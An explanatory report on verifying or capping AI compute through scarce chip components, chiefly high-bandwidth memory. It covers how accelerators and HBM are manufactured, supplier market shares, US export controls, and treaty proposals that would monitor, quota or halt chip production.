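# Verifying and capping AI compute through high-bandwidth memory and other scarce chip components

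## What an AI chip is made of and who makes the parts

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor package built to do the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions behind AI models in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend are the best-known families. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025, about half of them Nvidia's, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. People in the field call the computing power of these chips "compute".

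Training and running advanced AI takes a great deal of compute, so a government or treaty body that wants to measure or limit how much AI work a country can do can start with the chips. The most obvious way is to count finished accelerators. An authority could also, or instead, count or limit the parts in every accelerator that only a handful of firms can make, above all a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Whether that would work depends a good deal on how the parts are assembled.

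### The processor

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators but leave the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips under contract. The foundry works on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes how a machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. The foundry repeats this on successive layers of material, over hundreds of steps, until the transistors and their wiring are complete. It then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. One wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies.

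The finest features need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. One company in the world, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the processor dies. The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend chips (roughly 6% of accelerators in 2025) come through a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Analysts often give TSMC about 90% of world capacity for the advanced processes that accelerators use, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components uses a range of 85% to 95%. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including cheap chips, is lower. The research firm TrendForce put it at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Counterpoint Research put it at 75% in the third quarter,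 with Samsung next at about 6.4%, according to Lahiri (2026), in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*

### The memory

Other firms make the memory in separate factories. AI work needs fast memory because a chip's arithmetic units sit idle when they have to wait for data. Each time a language model produces another word or part of a word, the chip rereads the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and stored data about the conversation so far. The memory must deliver all this at terabytes per second to keep the arithmetic units busy.

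Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, is cheap and holds a lot of data, but the path between it and the processor is narrow. HBM uses the same basic kind of memory with a far wider path. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), an HBM stack consists of eight or twelve DRAM dies stacked on a base die, a logic chip that connects them to the processor. Through-silicon vias, tiny vertical connections running through the dies, carry power and signals from each layer to the one above. In the HBM3E generation, more than a thousand wires run between each stack and the processor next to it.

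The wires between the memory stack and the processor have to be short, so the stack must sit right against the processor's edge. Only two of the processor's four edges are free for memory, since the other two carry connections to the outside. Engineers therefore add capacity by making the stacks taller.

People use "chip" to mean either a single memory die or a whole stack. A shipment of one million twelve-layer stacks contains twelve million DRAM dies, plus a million base dies. Mistaking the die count for a stack count would overstate the number of accelerators the shipment can supply by a factor of about twelve.

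To make HBM, a memory company adds equipment to a DRAM production line. It needs tools that etch the vias and fill them with metal, grinders that thin the wafers, more capacity for placing tiny solder bumps on both faces, and bonding machines that align one die on another to within a few thousandths of a millimeter or better. Patel and colleagues identify the via tools as the main limit on how fast a firm can convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, and the industry now quotes HBM capacity in terms of via capacity. The vias also take up room on the die. SK Hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter, compared with 0.296 for one of its ordinary DRAM products, so a gigabyte of HBM uses much more wafer area.

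Stacking also wastes some memory dies. If each bonding step succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of stacks still work after eight steps and about 89% after twelve. (Patel and colleagues use the same simple model but print 87% for twelve steps, slightly below the calculated figure.) Real yields are harder to predict, because small flaws that are harmless in a short stack can add up in a tall one. A count of parts therefore has to allow for memory dies that leave the wafer but never become part of a working stack.

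Three companies dominate the business: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives their shares of HBM revenue (because of rounding, the last column adds up to 101%):

| Maker | Q2 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 57% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 18% |

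Samsung more than doubled its share in a year, and Counterpoint Research expects it to gain more as it ships HBM4, the next generation. The ranking among the three suppliers can therefore change quickly. The number of suppliers has been steadier, although new ones can still enter. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts the three at 97% of HBM wafer production and describes ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, as producing an older generation of HBM.

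Shares of the whole DRAM market are quite different from shares of the high-bandwidth memory market, and the two are easily confused. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung led the whole DRAM market with 38%, ahead of SK Hynix at 29%, Micron at 21% and CXMT at 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Almost all of CXMT's 9% is ordinary memory.

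### Packaging, testing and the server

The memory makers ship their finished HBM stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the processor die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with wiring fine enough to carry the many connections between them. An ordinary circuit board cannot hold wires that close together.

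Virtually all high-end accelerators are packaged using CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so outsiders rely on industry estimates. The estimates Epoch AI collected range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025, and from 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026.

Accelerators differ in how many memory stacks they carry, and the count can be ambiguous even for a single model. The circuit board of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has six memory stacks around the processor. Grunewald and Phenicie note that the two main versions ship with five enabled, while a third version uses all six. An inspector looking at the package and a customer reading the specification sheet could therefore reach different counts in good faith.

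After wafer testing and dicing, a processor spends about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing, according to Epoch AI. The final tests include a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. If packaging fails, the manufacturer may have to scrap the processor together with its memory, which is the more expensive part. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the component cost of an AI chip in early 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025, while the processor die stayed near 13% or 14%.

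A handful of companies handle nearly everything up to the end of packaging, but the accelerators then pass through many companies in many countries. Nvidia delivers its data center products as complete racks, subsystems or single modules, and one Blackwell design links 72 GPUs in a single liquid-cooled system. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists server manufacturers, system integrators and distributors among its direct customers. This spread is a large part of the appeal of counting earlier in the supply chain.

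### Measuring compute

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP measures an amount of work, such as the total needed to train a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a full day (86,400 seconds) performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. A limit on a chip's FLOP/s does not limit the total FLOP it can perform, because a slow chip can do any amount of work if it runs for long enough.

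Accelerators differ widely in speed, so analysts convert unit counts to H100-equivalents. The usual method, set out in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, is to divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (a low-precision format common in AI) by that of an H100, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Unit counts understate growth when newer chips are faster. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs that Google's partner Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, but their total computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

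The unit is based on the peak arithmetic speed in a chip's specification and does not account for memory. Two chips with the same rating can therefore perform quite differently if one spends more time waiting for data.

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain with so few makers that controlling them controls the product. EUV lithography is the extreme case, with one maker, and HBM is another, with three. A chokepoint can last until rivals learn the technique. A bottleneck, by contrast, is the input in shortest supply at a given time, which limits how many accelerators the industry can build. The tightest input shifted from packaging in late 2024 to HBM a year later.

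### Verifying, capping and the second count

Verifying compute means showing others how much exists, while capping it means keeping it below some limit. A country could open its records and let foreign inspectors confirm that it owns three million H100-equivalents without accepting any limit on buying more. Conversely, the United States restricts HBM sales to China without having to prove anything to China.

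Capping and verifying compute also require different information. A cap on HBM production would slow the building of new accelerators even if nobody knew where the existing ones were. It would not affect the roughly 20 million accelerators already shipped, which a verifier would have to find. Rivals who agree to a mutual limit need both a cap and verification, since each will want evidence that the other is complying.

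AI Frontiers points out that export controls can single out HBM because manufacturers make it separately from the processor and join the two only in packaging. The same separation helps verification by giving an inspector a second count. TSMC knows how many processor dies it has made, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron know how many HBM stacks they have shipped. These companies, most of them in different countries, keep separate records for their own purposes.

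Suppose a designer reports that it built one million accelerators last year with eight memory stacks in each. The memory makers' records should then show about eight million stacks going to that designer, plus some extra for breakage and inventory. If the records show ten million, somebody has to explain the other two million, which would be enough for 250,000 more accelerators. To hide those accelerators, the designer would need the memory makers to falsify their records too, or would have to get memory elsewhere.

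The comparison works better with memory than with advanced processor wafers, because HBM has few other uses. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. Most of the remaining dies went into phones, personal computers and other products. A large unexplained quantity of HBM therefore probably went into accelerators, whereas a similar quantity of advanced wafers might well have gone into phones.

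How independent the second count is depends on its source. Processors and HBM stacks both go to TSMC's packaging lines, so counting the stacks there means relying on the same company that made the processors. Some designers buy HBM themselves (Amazon does, according to Patel and colleagues), and their purchase records can't serve as a check on their own declarations. Samsung sells HBM and also runs a foundry, which makes base dies for HBM, as The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) mentions. The strongest second count would come from the memory factories' own production and shipping records.

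Epoch AI already does something similar with public data. It estimates how many accelerators each designer has built, calculates how many parts they contain, and compares the result with a separate estimate of how many parts the suppliers produced. It also has to adjust the dates, because the memory goes into the package about eight weeks before the finished accelerator ships. Public data allow only a rough comparison. For TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2025, Epoch AI's supply estimates were 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, depending on the quarter. For HBM, it has to estimate the size of the market in dollars from one supplier's revenue and estimated market share, and it is more confident in the annual totals than in any single quarter.

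## What has been proposed, and what each proposal would control

Governments and researchers have focused on memory for different reasons, and a scheme designed for one purpose can be nearly useless for another. The United States restricts HBM exports to hold back China's AI industry. Some treaty drafters want to put inspectors in memory factories, or to limit or stop chip production. Other proposals would use the memory already installed in a data center to decide whether its owner has to register it, or to check what the chips are doing.

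### Keeping memory from a rival

Export control is the only one of these ideas in force. In July 2024 the US government was considering a rule to stop Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung from supplying Chinese firms with HBM2 or anything newer, according to *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China’s access to AI memory chips* (2024). That December it imposed controls that CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes as the first country-wide restriction on advanced HBM exports to China, with narrower rules for older HBM based on the buyer and the use. The main targets were Huawei and SMIC, the only Chinese foundry that could plausibly make Huawei's processors.

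The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls within the Commerce Department, allows some exports of controlled memory under its *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, depending on the exporter and the destination. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country, and its ultimate parent company must not be based in Macau or in a country on a restricted list that includes China.

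A rule like this doesn't require China's cooperation or a count of how much HBM exists. It sets no ceiling for anyone else, so the three memory makers can produce as much HBM as they like and sell it to American chip designers. The rule also gives China no evidence of U.S. restraint and no reason to open its own factories to inspection.

### Watching production, or stopping it

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and move nearly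 all AI chips into monitored facilities.

Article VI of their draft would monitor chip production from fabrication onward. It lists HBM fabrication first among the stages to monitor, followed by logic chip fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could also limit the total number of AI chips made each year, while allowing for replacements and modest growth. The drafters worry about "breakout", in which a country builds up capacity inside the agreement, withdraws, and trains a dangerous system before anyone can respond.

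Inspectors would monitor the memory factories, but the limit would apply to finished chips, not to HBM stacks. The rules on sales are looser still. They cover AI chips and the machines that make them, but not HBM stacks sold separately. A separate stack would presumably count as a "non-AI advanced computer chip", a category for other chips made on a 28-nanometer process or better. Members could trade those freely with one another and would need authorization only to sell to outsiders. The draft leaves many definitions to annexes, which could confirm or change this classification. However, Article V would bar owners of broken or retired AI chips from salvaging or reselling the parts without permission.

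*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls further up the supply chain, with an international body keeping a register of critical items. The first tier covers EUV machines, chip design software and inspection tools. The second covers consumables such as photomasks and specialty gases, and the third covers packaging equipment, including the machines for making HBM and for joining it to the processor. The register would help an inspector spot a new memory factory being set up, but it would not show how many HBM stacks existing factories produce.

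They propose quotas on output, modeled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled drugs and OPEC's coordination of oil output. Governments would agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip, using compute density, memory bandwidth or benchmark scores. Producing countries would then divide an allowance among their manufacturers. Manufacturers would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping records. These quotas, too, would apply to finished chips.

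PauseAI, which campaigns for an international ban on building superintelligence, lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron in *Building the Pause Button* among the choke points where governments could apply pressure. The list also includes ASML, TSMC and the suppliers of optics and photoresist. PauseAI proposes no limit on how much memory the three memory makers may produce.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a Chip Production Moratorium. It is the closest proposal to an actual production cap, and it would set the cap at zero. They reason that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. In mid-2025 they cited forecasts that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years, so the moratorium's effect would depend heavily on how soon it began. They also think rivals could verify it "with ease", because each side would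 only have to confirm that the other was making no new cutting-edge chips, without checking what existing chips were running.

Verification is easy only if the factories close completely. Barnett and colleagues rate a verified shutdown as technologically ready, because satellite images and electricity use would reveal a plant that restarted. They give only a medium rating to inspecting a working factory to confirm that it makes no more than a permitted number of chips, or only permitted designs.

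A moratorium on HBM alone would cost the rest of the economy less than a general shutdown, but it would be considerably harder to verify from outside. HBM starts on production lines for ordinary DRAM, so closing those lines would also cut off memory for phones and laptops. If they stayed open, satellite images would show a busy factory whether or not it was making HBM. Inspectors could seal the tools that etch vias and bond the stacks, but they would have to be inside the building to do it.

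### Using memory that is already installed

The MIRI draft also uses memory to define a "covered chip cluster," which would have to be housed in a declared facility. The term covers any group of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 GB). The memory test is meant to stop people from training a large model across many small groups of chips, each slow enough to escape registration.

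*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) mentions a memory ceiling for unmonitored clusters as one possible response if this kind of distributed training improves. If the ceiling failed, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, but they would then have to track more and smaller groups of chips.

Few people want memory to be the main measure of compute. Scher and colleagues write that HBM matters for training, but less than operations per second. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that a chip's rated speed can overstate its performance when slow memory holds the chip back, and that comparing its arithmetic rate with its memory traffic would show this. They still prefer FLOP or FLOP/s as the legal trigger because memory measures are complicated and vary too much. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices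 as possible ways to measure compute.

Memory can also hold evidence of what a chip has been doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a family of designs called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). A secure processor would sit with the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which a verifier could compare with the work the owner had declared. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips.

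These designs don't require a count of the world's HBM. A register of clusters doesn't require one either, because an inspector can add up the memory in a server hall without knowing which factory made it.

### How the proposals treat components

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorts their measures under three problems. The first is escape, in which someone uses chips inside a monitored facility to break the rules. The second is uncontrolled acquisition, in which newly made chips never reach a monitored facility. The third is hidden capacity, which consists of existing chips that the authorities don't know about.

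They found that the proposals concentrate on escape. Their tables list fifteen kinds of measure against escape, eleven against uncontrolled acquisition and eight for finding hidden capacity. Component controls belong mostly under acquisition, where the measures that bear on supply are spread unevenly:

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip production | 6 |
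| Inspecting chip factories | 3 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | 2 |
| Caps on chip production | 2 |

Only the MIRI draft and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues include caps. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes production tracking, a registry of chip locations and reports on compute use, but not factory inspections. Scher and Thiergart include all four. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also includes factory inspections, for example to check that new chips contain any control features the parties had agreed on.

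The table has no row for memory because no published treaty design appears to make HBM alone its unit of account. Koopmanschap and Barten cite HBM as a reason to expect chip tracking to work. They argue that there are so few memory makers, packaging plants, advanced chip factories and EUV suppliers that governments could monitor production or, as a last resort, halt it. HBM plays much the same role in the other proposals.

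The finding about neglect deserves some caution. The eight proposals come from a small group of people. Aaron Scher is the lead author of two, and Koopmanschap helped write a third. The sample also leaves out the Chip Production Moratorium, which relies on production controls more than any other plan here. Researchers may also be giving uncontrolled acquisition less attention because it looks easier, since Koopmanschap and Barten think it is solvable today.

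Their confidence depends on the assumption that each government enforces the rules at home, and they acknowledge that they have not worked out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A second count is most useful for this check. If either government doubts the other's register of accelerators, it could test the register against the memory makers' records.

### Counting components or counting accelerators

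The case for components begins with that independence and with how few places an inspector would have to visit. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. It let inspectors watch the perimeters of former missile plants for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying vehicles large enough to carry a missile. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a similar hypothetical system for the chip industry, in which highly centralized upstream suppliers would file accounting reports on chipmaking machines and perhaps have their gates monitored.

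Counting memory also avoids some disputes over what counts as an AI chip. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, but they list large HBM capacity among the features that would help inspectors recognize one. An unfamiliar accelerator sold under a harmless name would still need HBM stacks, at least while designers rely on HBM.

Memory also has a diplomatic advantage over processors. Nearly all the processors come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, whose status complicates any treaty that includes China. The MIRI drafters suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Two of the three big memory makers are South Korean, and South Korea could sign a treaty without a special arrangement.

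The case for counting accelerators is that they do the computing. The same memory can feed a fast processor or a slow one, so the number of stacks is only a rough guide to computing power. Accelerators can also still be identified after they leave the factory. The MIRI draft would have governments register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Once a stack is sealed inside a package with an accelerator, tracking the accelerator also tracks the stack.

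An accelerator can also enforce rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, counts operations against an allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner obtains a new license. An authority could refuse to license a smuggled chip. A memory stack only stores and delivers data, so a cap on stacks can't distinguish a hospital's chips from those of a secret training project. Scher and colleagues prefer monitored production to a ban largely because controls on accelerators can be selective, and they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

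But much of that advantage is not available yet, whereas factories can already hand over shipping records. Al Ramiah and colleagues think firmware licensing could be ready within a year, but rate its resistance to tampering as low. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes on-chip metering of computation as still needing research and development, and cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to get enough of them into use.

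Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centers. Covert data centers may be hard to find, and many small ones can train a model together, whereas chips come through a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor. The same reasoning applies to memory, which also has a narrow supply chain, with records kept by companies other than those that keep the chip records. The sensible way to verify compute is to register accelerators and audit the register against component records. Counting components alone would be a poor substitute because it would provide little information about the accelerators already installed or what any accelerator is doing. A component cap makes more sense alone because it can work without a complete register.

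Both uses depend on the supply staying concentrated. Barnett argues that governments can track new AI chips because few firms supply the HBM and the EUV machines and few factories make the chips. Tracking would become much harder if production spread out, and he considers the loss difficult to reverse. Ansari thinks the opportunity is already shrinking, while Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years.

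For memory, the number of makers probably matters less than whether they all take part. A fourth big producer that joined an agreement would add one more set of records to inspect, but one that stayed out would make the total unreliable, because nobody else could say how many stacks it had made. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a related open research question: which bottlenecks in the chip supply chain would matter most to a country trying to build AI chips in secret, and which are specific to AI. HBM is a strong candidate on both counts, since AI chips use most of it.

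### What each country would gain or give up

The United States has the most freedom under the present arrangement. It can tighten or loosen export controls without asking China, although it needs South Korea's help because Micron is the smallest of the three big memory makers. A treaty would put inspectors inside Chinese factories, which export controls can't do. In return, the United States would have to accept inspection at home and, as the MIRI drafters admit, give up its lead in AI. A worldwide cap on HBM would also hit American companies first, since US chip designers buy nearly all of it.

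Under the MIRI draft, China would gain access to AI chips, because sales between members would carry a presumption of approval, reversing current US policy. China would also hold a veto on the Executive Council. But it would have to let foreign inspectors into CXMT, SMIC and its data centers, and it would find it hard to become self-sufficient, because any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole Council, including the United States. A production quota based on today's output would be even worse for China, because its memory makers are still trying to catch up.

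Current diplomacy is far from that bargain. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) urge them to stick to technical exchanges about risks and safeguards, and reject both an arms-control approach and any trade of better chips for Chinese restraint. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to produce some limits on both countries' AI, but even he would leave export controls out of them. If the talks exclude chip access, China has much less reason to accept inspectors.

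South Korea would carry much of the burden of a component scheme. SK Hynix and Samsung sell most of the world's HBM, so most of the records, and the commercial secrets in them, would be theirs. Yet South Korea would not initially have a seat on the MIRI draft's Executive Council. The drafters expect to add states with "specific leverage over AI development", and South Korea is a clear example.

A cap would not necessarily ruin the Korean companies. Limiting output can raise the price of each unit, as it has for OPEC's members, and an agreement that included China might reopen a market that US rules have closed. Still, in July 2026 the trade association SEMI, whose members include all three big memory makers, urged the White House to avoid memory "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. SEMI was writing about a memory shortage, and it wanted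 tax relief on consumer electronics and support for long-term supply contracts, but an HBM cap would also be an intervention in capacity. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that SEMI could help write the reporting standards for a chip registry, which its members would probably accept much more readily than a quota.

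## Choosing which component to control

Five criteria are a better guide to choosing a component than price or scarcity, which can change within a year, while a control has to last longer: whether every frontier accelerator needs the component, whether little else uses it, whether few sites make it, whether inspectors can count it in agreed units, and whether a country that lost access would need years to replace it. Much of the interest in controlling HBM comes from price and scarcity, since it is the most expensive part of an accelerator and at present the hardest to buy.

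The table applies these questions to HBM, advanced packaging, leading-edge processor wafers (from TSMC's 3 to 5 nanometer processes), EUV machines, and the tools that turn memory dies into HBM stacks.

| Component | Every frontier accelerator needs it | Little else uses it | Few sites make it | Units can be counted | Replacing it takes years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, three main makers | Yes | Yes |
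| Advanced packaging | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly TSMC | Partly | Yes for a rival, but TSMC expands fast |
| Leading-edge processor wafers | Nearly | No, but changing | Yes, mostly TSMC | Partly | Yes |
| EUV machines | Nearly | No | Yes, one maker | Yes, easily | Yes, probably the longest |
| HBM stacking and bonding tools | Yes, as long as it needs HBM | Bonders yes, via tools no | Few makers, more entering | Machines yes, their output no | Uncertain |

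HBM does best in this comparison. Patel and colleagues found that all the leading accelerators for generative AI use it. EUV machines and leading-edge wafers are rated "nearly" because of Huawei, whose chips are made by a Chinese foundry without EUV.

The components differ most in how much of their supply goes to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four big US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) take nearly all the HBM and 80% to 85% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, but only about 11% of leading-edge wafers. These figures understate AI's share, since Epoch AI doesn't track Huawei, Microsoft, Meta and several other designers.

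The 11% figure for wafers is also going out of date. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects AI to take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The forecast covers only one process generation, so it isn't directly comparable with the 11%. Still, a limit on 3-nanometer wafers in 2027 would mainly affect AI companies, while a limit on leading-edge wafers in 2025 would have mainly affected phone and PC makers.

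EUV machines are the easiest to count, and cost about $200 million each according to PauseAI. HBM stacks are small and numerous, but they are separate finished products, and each accelerator contains a known number of them. Wafer counts are harder to interpret because the number of processors on a wafer depends on the size of the die and the share of dies that work. The number of packages on a CoWoS wafer also varies by product.

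Bonding machines are easy to count, but two factories with the same number of them could produce quite different numbers of stacks. SK Hynix heats a batch of stacks to form their joints all at once. Samsung and Micron use heat and pressure to form the joints one layer at a time, which is slower.

Supply has grown faster for packaging than for any other component. Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and TSMC more than quadrupled it over the next two years. A rival would find it much harder to expand this way, as Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC with comparable scale or yield. A cap would therefore depend more on TSMC's cooperation than on the current number of packaging lines.

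### Why a shortage is a poor guide

The four big designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share had reached an estimated 63% by the end of 2025, with a range of 54% to 73%, according to Digital Today.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) gives a newer but much broader estimate. It forecasts that memory and flash storage of all kinds will absorb 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Part of that rise comes from higher prices. If HBM prices doubled, HBM's share of spending would rise even if companies bought no more stacks, so cost shares are a poor guide to what a government could control.

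Scarcity affects how soon a cap takes effect. Suppose governments had halved the world's output of leading-edge wafers in 2025. AI chip designers were using about 11% of the original output, so the remaining half would have covered their needs more than four times over. They would have had to outbid phone and PC makers, which Epoch AI thinks they could do fairly easily. But they were already buying almost all HBM, so any cut of more than a few percent would soon have reduced accelerator production.

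But the scarcest component changes over time. Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. A modest cap on HBM might not have slowed them then, because much of the HBM supply was going to other buyers, many of them Chinese. HBM became the limit during 2025.

The packaging shortage has since eased further. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports a TrendForce projection that TSMC's shortfall in CoWoS capacity will narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. Processor wafers may be the next bottleneck. According to IFP, TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometer wafers was three times capacity. Nvidia's Rubin chips use that process. AI companies also need data centers and power, and CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, points out that chip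 manufacturing was not always what held them back.

Forecasters disagree about how long memory will stay short:

- SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects 2027 to be the worst year and the shortage to last until at least 2030, according to Roach (2026), in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*. Kwak said this on the day the company listed on Nasdaq, when a long shortage was good news for its shares.
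- The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, as Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*, reported in September.
- TrendForce said in November that prices of ordinary DRAM would not fall before the end of 2027, according to IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌*.
- Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, told Fortune (2026) that this boom looks like the earlier ones, only bigger.

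An HBM surplus looks unlikely in 2027. Analysts expect supply to meet only about 60% of demand by the end of that year, according to Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. A cap set at current output would therefore bind for at least a year or so. After that, its designers would be relying on the shortage to last, in a market that has moved between shortage and surplus many times.

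A long shortage also attracts new makers. 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* reports that TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise 121% in 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. American computer makers short of ordinary memory have been looking at China's CXMT, whose first-quarter 2026 sales were more than eight times those of a year earlier, according to The Wire China. A cap would deliberately keep HBM prices high, and any producer that stayed outside the agreement would profit from them.

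### Machines act later but last longer

A control on machines avoids some of this trouble, because a new memory maker has to buy equipment before it can sell anything. But it takes longer to work, because refusing to sell new machines does not affect factories that are already running. A cap on stacks could reduce accelerator shipments within a few months, once designers had used up their inventories, because memory goes into the package only about eight weeks before an accelerator ships.

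Samsung's building projects give an idea of the delay. Its P5 memory factory in Pyeongtaek broke ground in November 2025 and should open in 2028 (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand*). In November 2026 Samsung began building a plant at Onyang to stack and package HBM. iXBT's *Samsung вложит $34 млрд в производство памяти HBM* (2026) gives a planned opening date of June 2028, but mass production may not start until May 2029. Equipment accounts for 40 trillion won of the 46 trillion won ($34 billion) budget. If governments blocked that equipment today, Samsung would lose no output for a year and a half or more, but it would then have paid for a building it couldn't equip.

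Controls on equipment usually take effect slowly, but withdrawing service can act faster because complicated machines need their makers' engineers. In 2025 the South Korean firm Hanmi, which had a near-monopoly on bonders for HBM, withdrew its service teams from SK Hynix's factories after SK Hynix placed a large order with a rival, Hanwha. Patel and colleagues judged that without service, SK Hynix would within months, if not weeks, have been unable to ship its main products. Hanwha had not yet delivered its machines, and a batch from another supplier, ASMPT, did not work for SK Hynix's twelve-layer stacks. SK Hynix gave Hanmi a small order and the engineers came back.

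That episode shows how much power a toolmaker can have and how it can lose that power. SK Hynix had started buying from other suppliers before the dispute, and ASMPT and Besi are improving their machines. Bonders may remain a chokepoint for a few years, but a treaty should not assume that Hanmi's records will cover them all. The tools used to make vias are even harder to control, because the etching and plating equipment has many other uses in chipmaking.

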